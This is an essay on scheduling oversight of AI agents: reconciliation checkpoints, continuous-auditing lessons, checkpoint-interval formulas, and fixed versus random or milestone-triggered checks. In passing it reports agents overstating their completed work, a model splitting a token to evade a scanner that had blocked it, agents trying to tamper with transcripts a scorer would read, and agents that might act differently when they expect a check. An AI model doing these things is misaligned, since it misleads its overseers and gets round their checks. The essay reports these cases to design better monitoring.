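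A check that runs only when the agent acts also misses the agent's omissions. If the agent skips invoice 57, there is no payment to examine, so the omission appears only when someone compares all invoices with all payments. A full comparison is also needed to catch approved entries that the agent changes by accident while doing something else. Even these full comparisons need a fixed schedule only if the records are slow or expensive to fetch.

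Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *MCAIR* that a continuous monitor can reduce false reports without an outside record. Their monitor is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At every step, it estimates the risk that the agent's final report will overstate what it has done. If the risk exceeds 50%, the software prompts the agent to review its own history and correct any unsupported claim.

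The researchers tested this on tasks built largely around missing files and broken tools, with prompts that urged the agent not to give up. The share of runs with an overstated report fell from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B. Without the monitor, instructing the agent to report failures honestly lowered the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%, respectively. Both models are small and have published weights. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

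The monitor also has a narrower purpose than reconciliation. Xu and colleagues count a report as faithful if it matches the transcript. Suppose the bank's tool had wrongly confirmed the payment for invoice 91. The agent's report that it had paid would count as faithful, even though the supplier had not received the $480.

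## What accountants learned from continuous auditing

Accountants have debated occasional versus continuous checks since the late 1980s, and they work with the kind of records that made reconciliation effective in the invoice run. They have experience with two problems that anyone overseeing an agent will face: how many transactions to add up before testing the total, and what to do when the tests raise more alarms than people can investigate.

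### From samples to every transaction

In a periodic audit, an auditor examines a month's or a year's records after the period has ended, and rarely has time to read them all. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a traditional sample covers only hundreds of records out of millions. Such a sample gives a fair picture of common errors but usually misses rare ones. A random sample of 300 payments will contain about 15 wrong ones if 5% of all payments are wrong. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the sample has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999^300) of containing a wrong one.

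Reconciliation covers the whole period instead of a sample. Bookkeepers do it as part of their ordinary work, sometimes at intervals set by law, and an auditor may later check that they did it properly.

In continuous auditing, software tests every transaction soon after it happens and passes the suspicious ones to an auditor. The term "continuous" is used loosely, since Svanberg and colleagues describe auditors who correct errors between audits as often as daily or as seldom as monthly. Some continuous auditing is therefore much like a frequent, automated reconciliation checkpoint. The method also combines two separate changes, covering all transactions and checking them sooner. A company could make only the first change by testing every transaction once a year.

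### The Bell Laboratories system and its successors

AT&T Bell Laboratories developed one of the first continuous auditing systems, which *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) presented as a way to audit large database systems. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) describes how it worked. The software drew key figures from large paperless systems into a workstation, where the company's internal auditors could explore them. It could start with reports those systems already produced, so the systems didn't have to change. A later phase would place monitoring inside the systems, which would let auditors see more but would also interfere more with the systems.

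Accounts differ on whether the company ever put the system into use. CFO's *The Never Ending Audit* (2002) reports that the company tested it for four years and never implemented it, while Kogan, Sudit and Vasarhelyi called it operational in 1999. A long trial could fit both descriptions. Vasarhelyi told the magazine that other departments resented the system and that its critics objected, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring."

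The critics' concern was reasonable, because monitoring a process is normally management's job, and auditors who help run a process may later have to judge their own work. Vasarhelyi replied that auditing is supervision. By 2002, financial companies such as Citibank and PayPal were testing similar software.

The 1999 paper by Kogan and colleagues set out a research programme on continuous auditing. Svanberg and colleagues credit it with distinguishing control-oriented tests, which check whether a company's safeguards work, from data-oriented tests, which check the transactions themselves. In the shop, a control-oriented test would check whether the agent opened the purchase order before it paid, and a data-oriented test would check whether it paid the right amount. Control-oriented tests usually raise fewer alarms. They could have exposed the agent that stopped looking up purchase orders,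 but not the size of the resulting loss.

In 2002, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi argued that even if the technology worked, continuous assurance would spread only where somebody needed it and would pay for it. Much of the cost of automated tests comes before their first use, when someone has to connect the records and write the tests. Suppose this setup costs the shop $2,000 and each check then costs $1, while a reconciliation by hand costs $100. The software pays for itself at the 21st check, so it makes sense for an owner who runs the agent every month with four checkpoints per run, but not for one who runs it once. This calculation leaves out the time people spend on alarms, which turned out to be the larger problem.

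### Exceptions in transactions and anomalies in totals

In *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* (2014), Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu simulated continuous auditing on nine months of procurement records from ten health-care facilities. Their design had two layers. The first tested every transaction against fixed rules and flagged violations as exceptions. The second used statistical models to predict totals and flagged those that differed too much from their predictions as anomalies.

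An auditor has to handle exceptions and anomalies differently. An exception identifies one transaction and the rule it broke, while an anomaly shows only that something unusual happened on a particular day or in a particular week. The auditor still has to look for the transaction responsible, and there may not be one, since a busy period at the facility can also produce a high total.

To compare three statistical models, the researchers planted errors in the records and counted how many each model detected and how many false alarms it raised. Planting errors makes this count possible, because nobody knows all the errors in real records. But if the records also contain a genuine error that nobody noticed and a model flags it, that detection counts as a false alarm.

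No level of aggregation was best for every error, but errors concentrated in a short period showed up better in daily totals than in weekly ones. For example, suppose a facility's daily payments vary with a standard deviation of $1,000 and the days are independent. An error of $4,000 on one day puts that day's total 4 standard deviations above normal. The total for a five-day week has a standard deviation of √5 × $1,000, or about $2,240, so the same error puts it only 1.8 standard deviations above normal.

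If the $4,000 is spread evenly over the five days, each daily total is only 0.8 standard deviations too high, while the weekly total is still 1.8 too high. In general, if an error of size E is spread over m of the n days in a period, and σ is the daily standard deviation, the signals are

E/(mσ) in each affected daily total and E/(σ√n) in the total for the period.

The longer total gives the stronger signal when m is greater than √n. In a five-day week, that means an error spread over at least three days. Five daily tests have more chances of a false alarm than one weekly test, so they need a somewhat higher threshold. The comparison leaves this out, which slightly favours daily totals.

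Neither total would expose the $800 a day at a threshold of 3 standard deviations. But if the error continued for four weeks, it would add $16,000 to a total with a standard deviation of about $4,470, or 3.6 standard deviations. A reviewer who doesn't know in advance what kind of error to expect should therefore test several periods at once and accept some extra false alarms. For an agent, the periods should be measured in payments instead of days, because an agent may handle a month's worth of invoices in an afternoon.

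In the simulation, correcting anomalies promptly also made later ones easier to detect, because uncorrected errors distort the data used for the next predictions. Suppose the software predicts each day's payments from the average of the previous ten days and flags unusual amounts using those days' standard deviation, normally $1,000. If a $5,000 error stays in those ten days, it raises the average by $500 and the standard deviation to about $1,870. A new error of $4,000 is then only (4,000 − 500)/1,870 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations above the prediction, instead of 4.

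This is a reason to check often besides stopping losses early. However, the researchers knew which errors they had planted and what the correct values were. An auditor needs time to find the error behind an unusual total, and the benefit shrinks if the investigation takes longer than the interval between tests. A monitor that learns from an agent's recent work could benefit in the same way if someone removes or corrects the faulty steps before it learns from them.

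### Why alarms outnumber errors

Full coverage can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare, a problem that sampling auditors never had. Suppose a test catches 90% of wrong payments and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. If 5% of payments are wrong, 83% of the payments it flags are actually wrong. If only 0.1% are wrong, the same test run on 100,000 payments flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 999 correct ones, so only 8% of the flagged payments are actually wrong.

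Svanberg and colleagues recount that even a modest number of alarms can be more than auditors can analyse, and that auditors who can't keep up go back to sampling or switch the system off.

Alles and colleagues ran into this problem in a 2006 pilot at Siemens, where software automatically tested the controls in the company's business systems. Tests of controls usually raise fewer alarms than tests of transactions, but Svanberg and colleagues list the pilot among those that produced more alarms than the audit department could handle. One suggested remedy was to turn off whole groups of rules that auditors considered least serious. That reduces the work immediately but removes all protection against the errors those rules would have caught.

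Rules are hard to tune. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a system that flags, among other things, purchases above $50,000 and suppliers less than two years old. Both rules flag a legitimate $75,000 order from a start-up, but neither flags a $49,999 purchase from a 25-month-old supplier, however suspicious the purchase is otherwise. Raising the limit to $75,000 would reduce alarms, but the auditors can't predict by how much without running the system again.

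Another remedy is to add payments up and test only the totals. This reduces the number of alarms, but the totals don't show which payment is wrong, and the calculation above shows that a total over a long period can hide a brief error. Auditors can also investigate a random sample of the alarms. The sample is unbiased, but on average it contains the same share of real errors as the full list.

Auditors can find real errors with fewer checks when the alarms are ranked. Rozario and Issa (2020), whose work Svanberg and colleagues summarise, looked for duplicate payments in the records of a US county. The list of suspicious payments had 6,980 entries, of which only seven were real duplicates. After the researchers ranked the entries using weights chosen by experts, auditors could find four of the seven by checking 800 entries. A random 800 would have contained 0.8 duplicates on average, so the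 ranking was about five times as efficient as chance. Even so, the auditors would have checked 200 entries for each duplicate they found and missed the other three.

### A threshold for pension records

Svanberg and colleagues tried to replace expert weights with a model that learns from past corrections. They worked with Sweden's agency for government employees' pensions, which relies on employers to report when somebody leaves a job. Some employers fail to report departures, and others report departures that never happened. The data covered 131,039 people and included more than 130 indicators, such as salary, type of contract and employer. For 6,538 people, or 5%, someone had later added or removed a leaving date, and the researchers used these corrections to label errors.

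They trained XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that each record was wrong, and tested it only on records not used in training. An auditor can then choose the lowest probability worth investigating. The table gives the results for four of these thresholds. The numbers of people in the first three rows are estimates from the published rates.

| Lowest probability flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that were known errors | Share of known errors found |
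|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 17,600 | 26% | 70% |
| 0.2 | about 9,300 | 36% | 51% |
| 0.3 | about 3,600 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1,612 | 73% | 18% |

At the strictest of these thresholds, auditors would check 1,612 people and find 1,177 errors. The list is manageable and has few false alarms, but it leaves out 82% of the known errors. Changing the threshold changes the workload but doesn't make the model better at telling errors from correct records. As with pausing payments, the best threshold depends on the cost of a check and the loss from an error. Svanberg and colleagues had no figures for either, so they could not say which threshold was best.

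Some of the false alarms may be genuine errors that nobody had corrected. The researchers expect the known errors to be only a fraction of the total, because the agency had no practical way to find them all. The model also learned from errors people had noticed, so it may be worse at detecting the kinds they usually miss.

Svanberg and colleagues overstate how much their method differs from earlier ones when they claim that none of those let auditors control the number of alarms like this. By their own account, a system by Li and colleagues (2016) already gave each transaction a suspicion score and used a threshold, and a company could rerun changed rules on old records to learn how many alarms they would raise. The researchers did not test a rule-based system on the pension data, so their results show that a learned ranking can be useful, but not how much better it is than a good set of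 rules.

They also calculated how much each indicator contributed to a given alarm. One employer's records were much more likely than average to contain errors, and another's were less likely. An auditor who knows this can call the first employer about its reporting instead of checking its employees one by one.

For this method, Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and they advise against using it where processes change quickly. The owner of a single shop will never collect that many errors. A company that runs the same agent for thousands of customers might, but its labels could go out of date if a new version of the model makes different mistakes. False claims of completion may be the easiest target because they are fairly common. In Advani's customer-service tests, about 7% of success reports were false, close to the error rate in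 the pension records.

### How people respond to continuous audits

Auditing can also change the behaviour of the people under audit. In *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* (2019), Barr-Pulliam gave 188 practising internal auditors a case about a vice president who would lose a bonus unless the division's profits rose. Half read that software audited the division continuously and had done so the day before. The others read that auditors came once every three years and had last come a year earlier. All then rated how likely the vice president was to manipulate the accounts, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

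The average rating was 5.85 with continuous audits and 7.35 with periodic ones. It was lowest, at 5.32, when the company also kept its auditing staff separate from those who advised on projects such as new software. These ratings are auditors' predictions about a fictional manager, so they suggest that auditors believe in deterrence but don't measure whether it occurs. The two audit frequencies were also very far apart, and a comparison of daily with monthly audits might have produced a much smaller difference.

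Barr-Pulliam also asked whether the auditors would report manipulation they found. With separate roles, 73% would do so under continuous audits and 67% under periodic ones. With combined roles, the figures were 66% and 48%. Overall, continuous auditing had no statistically significant effect on reporting. An effect appeared in the half of the experiment where the vice president could cut advertising to raise profits, but not in the half where the vice president could change an estimate of unpaid debts. More frequent evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a person who sees a problem will report it.

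Researchers disagree about whether advisory work impairs auditors' judgement. Barr-Pulliam cites an experiment by Plumlee (1985) in which internal auditors rated controls as stronger when they had designed them, but a later study by Church and Schneider found no significant effect. It would still be prudent not to leave the review of an agent's monitor entirely to the engineers who built it.

People subject to continuous audits may also learn how to avoid them. In experiments by Gonzalez and Hoffman that Barr-Pulliam summarises, prompt notices about violations improved compliance but also revealed where the monitoring deterred fraud poorly, and managers became more inclined to commit fraud there. Managers committed the least fraud when a computer detected the discrepancy and a person told them about it face to face.

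The model that split an authentication token in two after a scanner blocked it behaved similarly. The block revealed what the scanner was looking for. A designer could give the agent less detail about each alarm and keep the full explanation for the reviewer, but an honest agent needs to know what it did wrong to correct it. A reconciliation that compares results with a bank statement avoids part of this dilemma, because knowing how the comparison works doesn't help an agent that can't change the statement.

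The deterrence results transfer poorly to AI agents. The vice president stood to lose a bonus and could expect to be caught, whereas an agent has no bonus and can respond to oversight only if its context or training gives it information about that oversight. Daily checks also won't change how an agent behaves if it has misread an instruction.

### How audit departments use the results

Continuous auditing remains less common than its supporters expected. For *Continuous Auditing and Risk-Based Audit Planning*, Eulerich, Georgi and Schmidt surveyed heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They contacted 2,450 people and received 264 responses complete enough to analyse. Respondents rated how strongly information from continuous auditing influenced their department's plan of what to audit, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly), and the average was 2.35. The importance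 of data analysis in preparing an audit averaged 4.08, which suggests that many departments that rely on data still do not use it continuously in their planning.

Departments used continuous information more if they revised their plans during the year, worked closely with external auditors or supplied results for fraud prevention. Larger companies and those listed on a stock exchange used it less, after controlling for the other factors. Departments that used it more carried out more audits, and their heads rated their own contribution more highly. A survey like this can't establish the cause. Continuous information may make audits more efficient, or a well-run department may do more of everything.

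The use that Eulerich and colleagues studied combines the two methods of oversight. The software shows auditors where risk is rising rather than judging each transaction, and the auditors decide where to look more closely. An operator of agents could likewise use a lightweight monitor to choose which runs to reconcile in full. The operator could accept many more false alarms from this monitor than from one that stops the agent each time, because a false alarm leads to one extra review instead of an interruption. But this works only if someone can change the plan, and the average for revising plans during the year was also low, at 2.38.

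### Where ledgers and agents differ

The lessons about totals and alarms carry over to agents because they depend on arithmetic, but the checks' success depends on features of accounting that many agent tasks lack.

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in two accounts, once as a debit and once as a credit, and the two sides must be equal. If a clerk enters $450 on one side and $540 on the other, the totals differ by $90 and the clerk knows that something is wrong without seeing the invoice. The books still balance if the clerk enters the same wrong amount twice or forgets the transaction altogether, but the method gives every transaction a test that doesn't depend on its purpose.

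Purchases also follow fixed rules. The payment should match the order, and the goods should have arrived. An owner who asks an agent to make a website clearer, or to find out why sales have fallen, has no comparable rule and no second set of entries to check the work against. The invoice run is therefore a favourable example for reconciliation checkpoints, and testing them only on bookkeeping tasks would exaggerate how well they work elsewhere.

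For tasks between these extremes, someone can create a balance before the run begins. If an agent moves 10,000 customer records to a new database, the number of records and the sum of the customers' balances should be the same before and after. A program can check both in seconds. As in bookkeeping, equal totals would not prove that every record was right, because the agent could give one customer's balance to another.

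Accounting records also come from parties with different interests. A supplier who receives too little will complain, and the bank has its own reasons to keep its statement accurate. Companies also protect themselves by dividing work, so that the person who pays an invoice doesn't also approve it. The shop's agent both makes the payments and writes the ledger, which a careful accountant would question even if the agent were a trusted employee. The owner could restore some of that protection by having the bank's data enter the ledger automatically, without passing through the agent.

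## How often to check, and at which moments

The invoice example had a checkpoint every 250 steps, with no reason given for that number. The best interval depends mainly on the resources each check uses, how often errors begin, and what an error does before anyone finds it. Some errors only require the agent to redo some work, others cost money until someone notices them, and some do all their damage at once.

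### When the agent can redo the work

Suppose an agent has to take n steps that build on one another, and each step has a probability e of going wrong. A wrong step spoils every later step without any visible sign. After every k steps, a check examines those steps. If it finds an error, the agent returns to the state saved at the last successful check and redoes all k steps. Each check takes as much work as c steps.

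Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate the expected cost of this policy. A segment passes only if all k of its steps are right, which has probability (1 − e)^k. The agent therefore needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts per segment on average. Each attempt costs k + c, and there are n/k segments, so the total is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k).

The table applies this to a run of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate and a check that takes as much work as nine steps.

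| Steps between checks | Steps taken, including repeats | Cost of the checks | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 9,091 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,106 | 995 | 2,100 |
| 25 | 1,286 | 463 | 1,750 |
| 50 | 1,653 | 298 | 1,950 |
| 100 | 2,732 | 246 | 2,980 |
| 250 | 12,337 | 444 | 12,780 |

If the agent stops to check after every step, checking takes nine times as long as the work. If it checks every 250 steps, only about one attempt in 12 is free of errors, so it spends nearly all its time repeating work. With a single check at the end, it would need about 23 million steps to finish.

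The square root in the formula for the best interval comes from two opposing costs. Per step of the task, checks add c/k. Repeats add roughly ek, because a segment of k steps fails with a probability of about ek and the agent then redoes all of it. The sum c/k + ek is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives k = √(c/e), or 30 in the example. This approximation works when e and the product of c and e are both small. The exact minimum is

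k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − e).

In the example, this is about 26. An owner who used 30 instead would pay only about half a percent more.

The owner's estimate of the error rate doesn't have to be precise either. If the owner thought it was 0.25% or 4% when it was really 1%, the formula would give an interval of 56 or 11 steps. Either interval would bring the total to about 2,030, 16% more than the minimum. But much longer intervals are riskier than much shorter ones, because the amount of repeated work grows exponentially with the interval.

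An owner with no estimate of the error rate can start with frequent checks and lengthen the interval as the agent completes more steps without an error. After 300 such steps, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. After 3,000, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, and at that rate the best interval is about 90 steps. The owner should return to the short interval when the model or the kind of task changes.

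The formula resembles J. W. Young's rule for how often a computer should save its state in case of a crash, which gives a best interval of √(2c/e), or 42 steps here. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two formulas differ because a crash stops the computer at once, so it loses half a segment of work on average, while an agent with a silent error continues to the end of the segment and loses all of it.

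### What the formula assumes

The result depends on each check requiring some fixed amount of work, however long the segment. If a check takes twice as much work for a segment twice as long, longer intervals save no checking work and lead to more repeated steps, so the agent should check every step. A model that reads each step of the transcript once comes close to this case. If a check also has a fixed part, such as logging in to the bank, the square-root rule applies again. If the fixed part takes as much work as nine steps and the comparison adds half a step's work for each step it covers, the best interval falls only from 26 steps to about 22.

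Even when each check adds a fixed amount of work, checking every step can minimize total work if the checks are small enough. At a 1% error rate, checking every step takes less total work than checking every second step when a check takes less than about 2% of the work of a step. A simple software rule could meet this condition, but a second language model that reads the step probably couldn't.

The formula also assumes that errors on different steps are independent. Zhao and colleagues show that a weaker condition still gives useful limits on the cost. If the error rate stays between 0.5% and 2%, whatever has happened so far, checking every 25 steps in the example has a cost between about 1,540 and 2,250. But the error rate has to stay in that range after a rollback too, and an agent that has misread the owner's instruction will probably misread it again. In the worst case, it repeats the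 same segment forever, so someone has to correct the cause before the agent tries again.

The third assumption is that the check is perfect. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good segments, the total rises by about 5% whatever the interval, so the best interval stays the same. Missed errors are worse, because the agent saves the faulty state and builds on it.

A light, imperfect check at every step can still be useful alongside a perfect check at longer intervals. Zhao and colleagues give an example with an error rate of 5%. The light check takes the equivalent of 0.2 steps, lets through 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The perfect check takes the equivalent of two steps. For a task of 1,020 steps, the policies compare as follows.

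| Policy | Cost per step of the task |
|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks at every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check at every step and a perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The combination uses the fewest resources because the light check removes most errors early, so the thorough check can run a tenth as often. It also guarantees a correct result, while the light checks alone leave a small chance of an error. Zhao and colleagues chose these numbers to show that a combination can work best, and a single method could do better if the checks required different amounts of resources. The example also assumes that the light check's mistakes are independent, but the delivery charges within the $15 tolerance were not independent.

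### A test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their forecasts with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits, then used the result in the next step. Using separate chains, the researchers estimated that the model got 4.9% of steps wrong and that asking it to check an answer cost 0.874 times as much as producing one.

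With e = 0.049 and c = 0.874, the formula gives a best interval of 3.8 steps, and the researchers' selection rule gave four. They fixed this choice before comparing it on 100 new chains with alternatives that included no checks, repeated sampling, and checking every step. Of the policies that met the target of at most 10% failures, checking every four steps used the fewest model calls. It failed on one of the 100 chains and used 25.2 model calls per chain, as forecast, with a 95% confidence interval of 24.1 to 26.4. The simple formula gives about 23.8 for these inputs, so the match supports the researchers' forecast more directly than it supports the formula.

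In another test, the researchers set the compute for each check at 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively used the least compute overall, as they had predicted.

The test favoured the method because a program did the checking, combining the constants for each segment and calculating the right answer, but the researchers counted each check as using the same resources as the model's own, less reliable check. A program that can calculate the answer also makes the model unnecessary for this task. The shop's bank statement is a more realistic kind of check, since an agent can use it to confirm a payment but not to choose the right one.

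The independence assumption matched the data less well. Error rates varied sharply between points in the chains, and a single rate did not fit the researchers' repeated samples. An interval of four steps still worked, perhaps because overhead changes so little near the best interval. Nothing in these chains affected the outside world, so the model could redo any step without consequences.

### Harm that grows until someone finds it

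The agent can't undo the $10 delivery charges by returning to a saved state, because the suppliers already have the money. The loss grows until someone notices.

Suppose a check costs c dollars, errors of this kind begin r times per hour on average, and each one then loses L dollars per hour. If the checks are t hours apart, they cost c/t per hour. An error is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it lasts t/2 hours on average before the next one. The total cost per hour is

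c/t + rLt/2.

Setting the derivative, −c/t² + rL/2, to zero gives the best interval:

t = √(2c/(rL)).

With a $5 check, one error every 200 hours and a loss of $40 per hour, this is √50, or about 7 hours. At this interval, the checks and the errors each cost about 71 cents per hour, for a total of $1.41. Hourly checks would bring the total to $5.10, and daily checks to $2.61.

Engineers face the same choice with machines whose failures stay hidden until an inspection. The book *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* assigns a cost to each check and a loss to each unit of time between a failure and its detection. Hiroshima University's *When should a product under warranty be inspected?* describes a production line that slowly drifts out of adjustment. Longer intervals between inspections reduce inspection costs but increase the loss from defective items, so the total cost forms a U-shaped curve.

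The square-root formula is an approximation for errors that are rare and begin at a constant rate. According to *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies*, finding the exact best interval requires a numerical search and knowledge of how failures are distributed over time. An agent's owner will rarely have that knowledge.

In the shop, the delivery-charge error loses $10 every five steps, or $2 per step. Suppose such an error begins once in 2,000 steps on average, and a reconciliation costs $100 by hand and $1 with a program, as before. The best interval between checks is then about 450 steps by hand and 45 steps with the program. Over a run of 1,000 steps, checks and losses together cost about $450 by hand and $45 with the program. The total falls to a tenth, although each check costs a hundredth as much, because the owner checks ten times as often.

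The unit here is steps because the shop loses money only when the agent makes payments, however many hours pass between them.

A less reliable check has to be run more often. If each check independently has a 50% chance of finding an existing error, the error lasts 1.5 intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval in the $5 example then falls from 7 hours to about 4. But if the check misses the same kind of error every time, running it more often adds cost without catching those errors.

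The error rate is also probably not constant for agents that compact their context, because the risk of losing a rule rises at each compaction. The model in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* further assumes that a check leaves the failure rate unchanged, but a reviewer who restores a missing rule lowers it. Both points favour checking soon after each compaction, even if the last regular check was recent.

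### Harm that no interval prevents

Some actions do all their damage immediately. Suppose each of the 200 payments has a 0.1% chance of going to a fraudster, in which case the shop permanently loses $5,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.1% × $5,000, or $1,000 per run, whether a reviewer checks each payment one step later or 250 steps later.

When a bad payment can't be reversed, the loss doesn't depend on the interval between checks. If each check costs c dollars, checks are t hours apart, and bad payments happen r times per hour and cost H dollars each, the total cost per hour is c/t + rH. This falls as t grows, so on cost alone the owner should never check after the fact. A check before the payment can reduce the loss. If it stopped 90% of the bad payments, the expected loss would fall from $1,000 to $100 per run.

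Later checks can still prevent a repeat. For example, once the owner knows about the fraudster, the agent can refuse the next invoice from the same account. Later checks can also catch the cause of a harmful action before the action happens, if the cause arises early enough. Suppose a rule drops out of the agent's context g steps before the agent first breaks it, and a reviewer checks every k steps whether all the rules are still there. If the loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, the chance that a check comes in time is g/k when g is smaller than k, and 100% otherwise.

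In the earlier example, the shop's agent lost the delivery rule at step 400 and broke it 249 steps later, at step 649. With checks every 250 steps, the chance that one comes in time is 99.6%. If the gap were ten steps, the chance would be 4%. If the first sign of trouble is the payment itself, there is no gap, and a check can't come in time however short the interval.

### Fixed intervals or chosen moments

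A fixed interval between checks doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared checks at fixed intervals with checks triggered by a monitor. A small, cheap model operated a computer, and a larger model took over when something seemed wrong.

Two lightweight classifiers read the agent's recent reasoning and actions after every step. One detected when the agent was stuck, for example because it kept repeating the same click, and called in the larger model. The other detected milestones, points where the agent appeared to have finished a meaningful part of the task. At each milestone, a stronger model received the original task, the steps since the last verified milestone, and screenshots from both milestones. It judged whether the agent was making progress and whether the screen matched what the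 user wanted. If either answer was no, the larger model took over.

Like reconciliation checkpoints, milestone checks compare accumulated work with the original goal. But they use the agent's own log and screenshots, so they could miss an error that only an outside record would reveal.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues had the larger model run the same check every three, five or seven steps. They tested both policies on OSWorld, which has tasks in desktop programs, and WebArena, which has tasks on websites. They report figures only for the best fixed interval on each benchmark.

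| Policy | OSWorld: tasks completed | OSWorld: cost per task | WebArena: tasks completed | WebArena: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 43.3% | $0.02 | 30.3% | $0.005 |
| Best fixed interval | 55.1% | $0.07 | 52.5% | $0.24 |
| Checks at selected moments | 58.2% | $0.05 | 58.8% | $0.21 |
| Large model alone | 60.1% | $0.13 | 60.1% | $0.34 |

Checks at selected moments did better and cost less on both OSWorld and WebArena. The difference in success on OSWorld is about 11 of roughly 360 tasks, which could be chance. On WebArena it is about 51 of roughly 810, which is harder to attribute to chance.

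Timing may not account for the whole difference, because the policy that checked at selected moments also had the detector for stuck agents, which the fixed policy lacked. Comparing milestone checks alone with fixed checks at the same cost would better isolate the effect of timing. The larger model also took 41% of the steps on OSWorld and 56% on WebArena under the policy with selected moments, so the success rates partly reflect its own work and don't measure how well the checks detected drift.

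Wei and colleagues suggest that fixed intervals did worse on WebArena because its runs are short. In a run of about ten steps, a check every five or seven steps can easily come too early to find an error or too late to correct it. OSWorld runs averaged about 25 steps, which gave fixed checks more chances to fall at a useful moment. If this explanation is right, the disadvantage of fixed intervals could shrink further in runs of 1,000 steps, but the experiment did not test runs that long.

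Checking an agent at selected moments requires a monitor that can recognise them. On held-out data, the milestone detector found 65% of the milestones, and 59% of its alarms were correct. The labels came from GPT-5.2, and two separate runs of that model agreed only moderately on what counted as a milestone. The detector for stuck agents found 92% of cases, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

An owner can combine the methods by checking at selected moments and setting a maximum interval in case the monitor misses one. In the shop, these moments could include each compaction, the first payment to a new supplier and the arrival of a new bank statement. If these checks promptly caught three quarters of the growing errors, leaving a quarter, the maximum interval could double under the square-root formula, from 7 hours to 14 in the $5 example.

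### Predictable or random timing

A person who knows when the next inspection will come can behave well just before it and badly afterwards. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies when this is a reason to inspect at random. In the paper's model, a firm can work to keep its quality high, and a regulator can learn the current quality only through a costly inspection. The public learns the result, so a good one improves the firm's reputation and profits.

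Inspections in this model motivate the firm to make an effort and give the regulator information it can use. Random inspections are best when the main concern is motivating the firm, and regular inspections are best when the main concern is informing the regulator.

A short calculation shows why random timing is better for incentives. Effort now benefits the firm only if an inspection comes before the effect wears off. An inspection after time τ is worth exp(−ρτ) to the firm, where ρ combines the firm's impatience with the speed at which quality changes. The firm keeps making an effort only if the expected value of exp(−ρτ) never falls below a threshold q, which rises with the cost of effort.

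With regular inspections, the incentive is weakest just after one, when the next is a full interval away, so the interval can be at most ln(1/q)/ρ. With random inspections at a constant rate m, the next one is equally likely to come at any moment, and the expected value is always m/(m + ρ). This reaches q when m = ρq/(1 − q). If ρ is 1 per year and q is 0.5, regular inspections must come at least every 0.69 years, while random ones need to average only one a year. Random timing therefore gives the same minimum incentive with 31% fewer inspections.

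Random timing is a wasteful way to gather information because some checks follow soon after the previous one, when little can have changed. In the model of growing harm, regular checks t hours apart find an error after t/2 hours on average, while random checks at the same average rate find it after t hours. With the $5 check, the best average interval for random checks is 5 hours, and the total cost is $2.00 per hour, compared with $1.41 for regular checks.

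When both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a period, then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times. In practice, American restaurants get random hygiene inspections, while aircraft get some checks after every 400–600 flight hours. Flight hours measure use, as steps do for an agent.

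The best timing for inspections can also change if the inspected party can report its own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an agent that can voluntarily disclose that it has stopped complying with a rule. In this model, compliance is highest when inspections are regular and the inspector suspends them while the agent reports a problem.

Regular checks suit most of the drift described so far, because an AI agent that has lost an instruction by accident doesn't adjust its behaviour to the schedule. Random timing would only delay detection in those cases. It becomes worthwhile if an agent might behave differently when it expects a check. There is reason to take this possibility seriously, since some agents, expecting a scorer to read their transcripts, tried out ways to tamper with them.

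The owner can leave the schedule out of the agent's context, but the agent might infer it from regular pauses. A simple compromise is to check once at a random moment within each interval. This raises the average delay from 6/12 to 7/12 of the interval, an increase of 17%, while completely random checks raise it by 100%. But after an early check, an agent that knows this method can expect no other check until the next interval begins.

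What a check covers also affects how much an agent could gain from knowing the schedule. In the model by Varas and colleagues, an inspection reveals only the firm's quality on that day. A reconciliation covers every payment since the last one, so a wrong payment made just after one checkpoint still appears at the next. The agent would gain from knowing the schedule only if it could repair or hide the evidence before the next checkpoint, or if the harm was irreversible by then.

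### A legal rule based on the number of open contracts

European law sets how often firms must reconcile their records of certain derivatives, based on the amount of business covered. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The rule applies to derivatives that two firms trade directly with each other and do not settle through a central clearing house. Each firm keeps its own records of these contracts, and the two sets can disagree.

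The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 149/2013* (2013) requires two firms with open contracts between them to compare the key terms of each contract and the value each firm assigns to it, so that they find discrepancies early. How often they must do this depends on the number of open contracts and the kind of firm.

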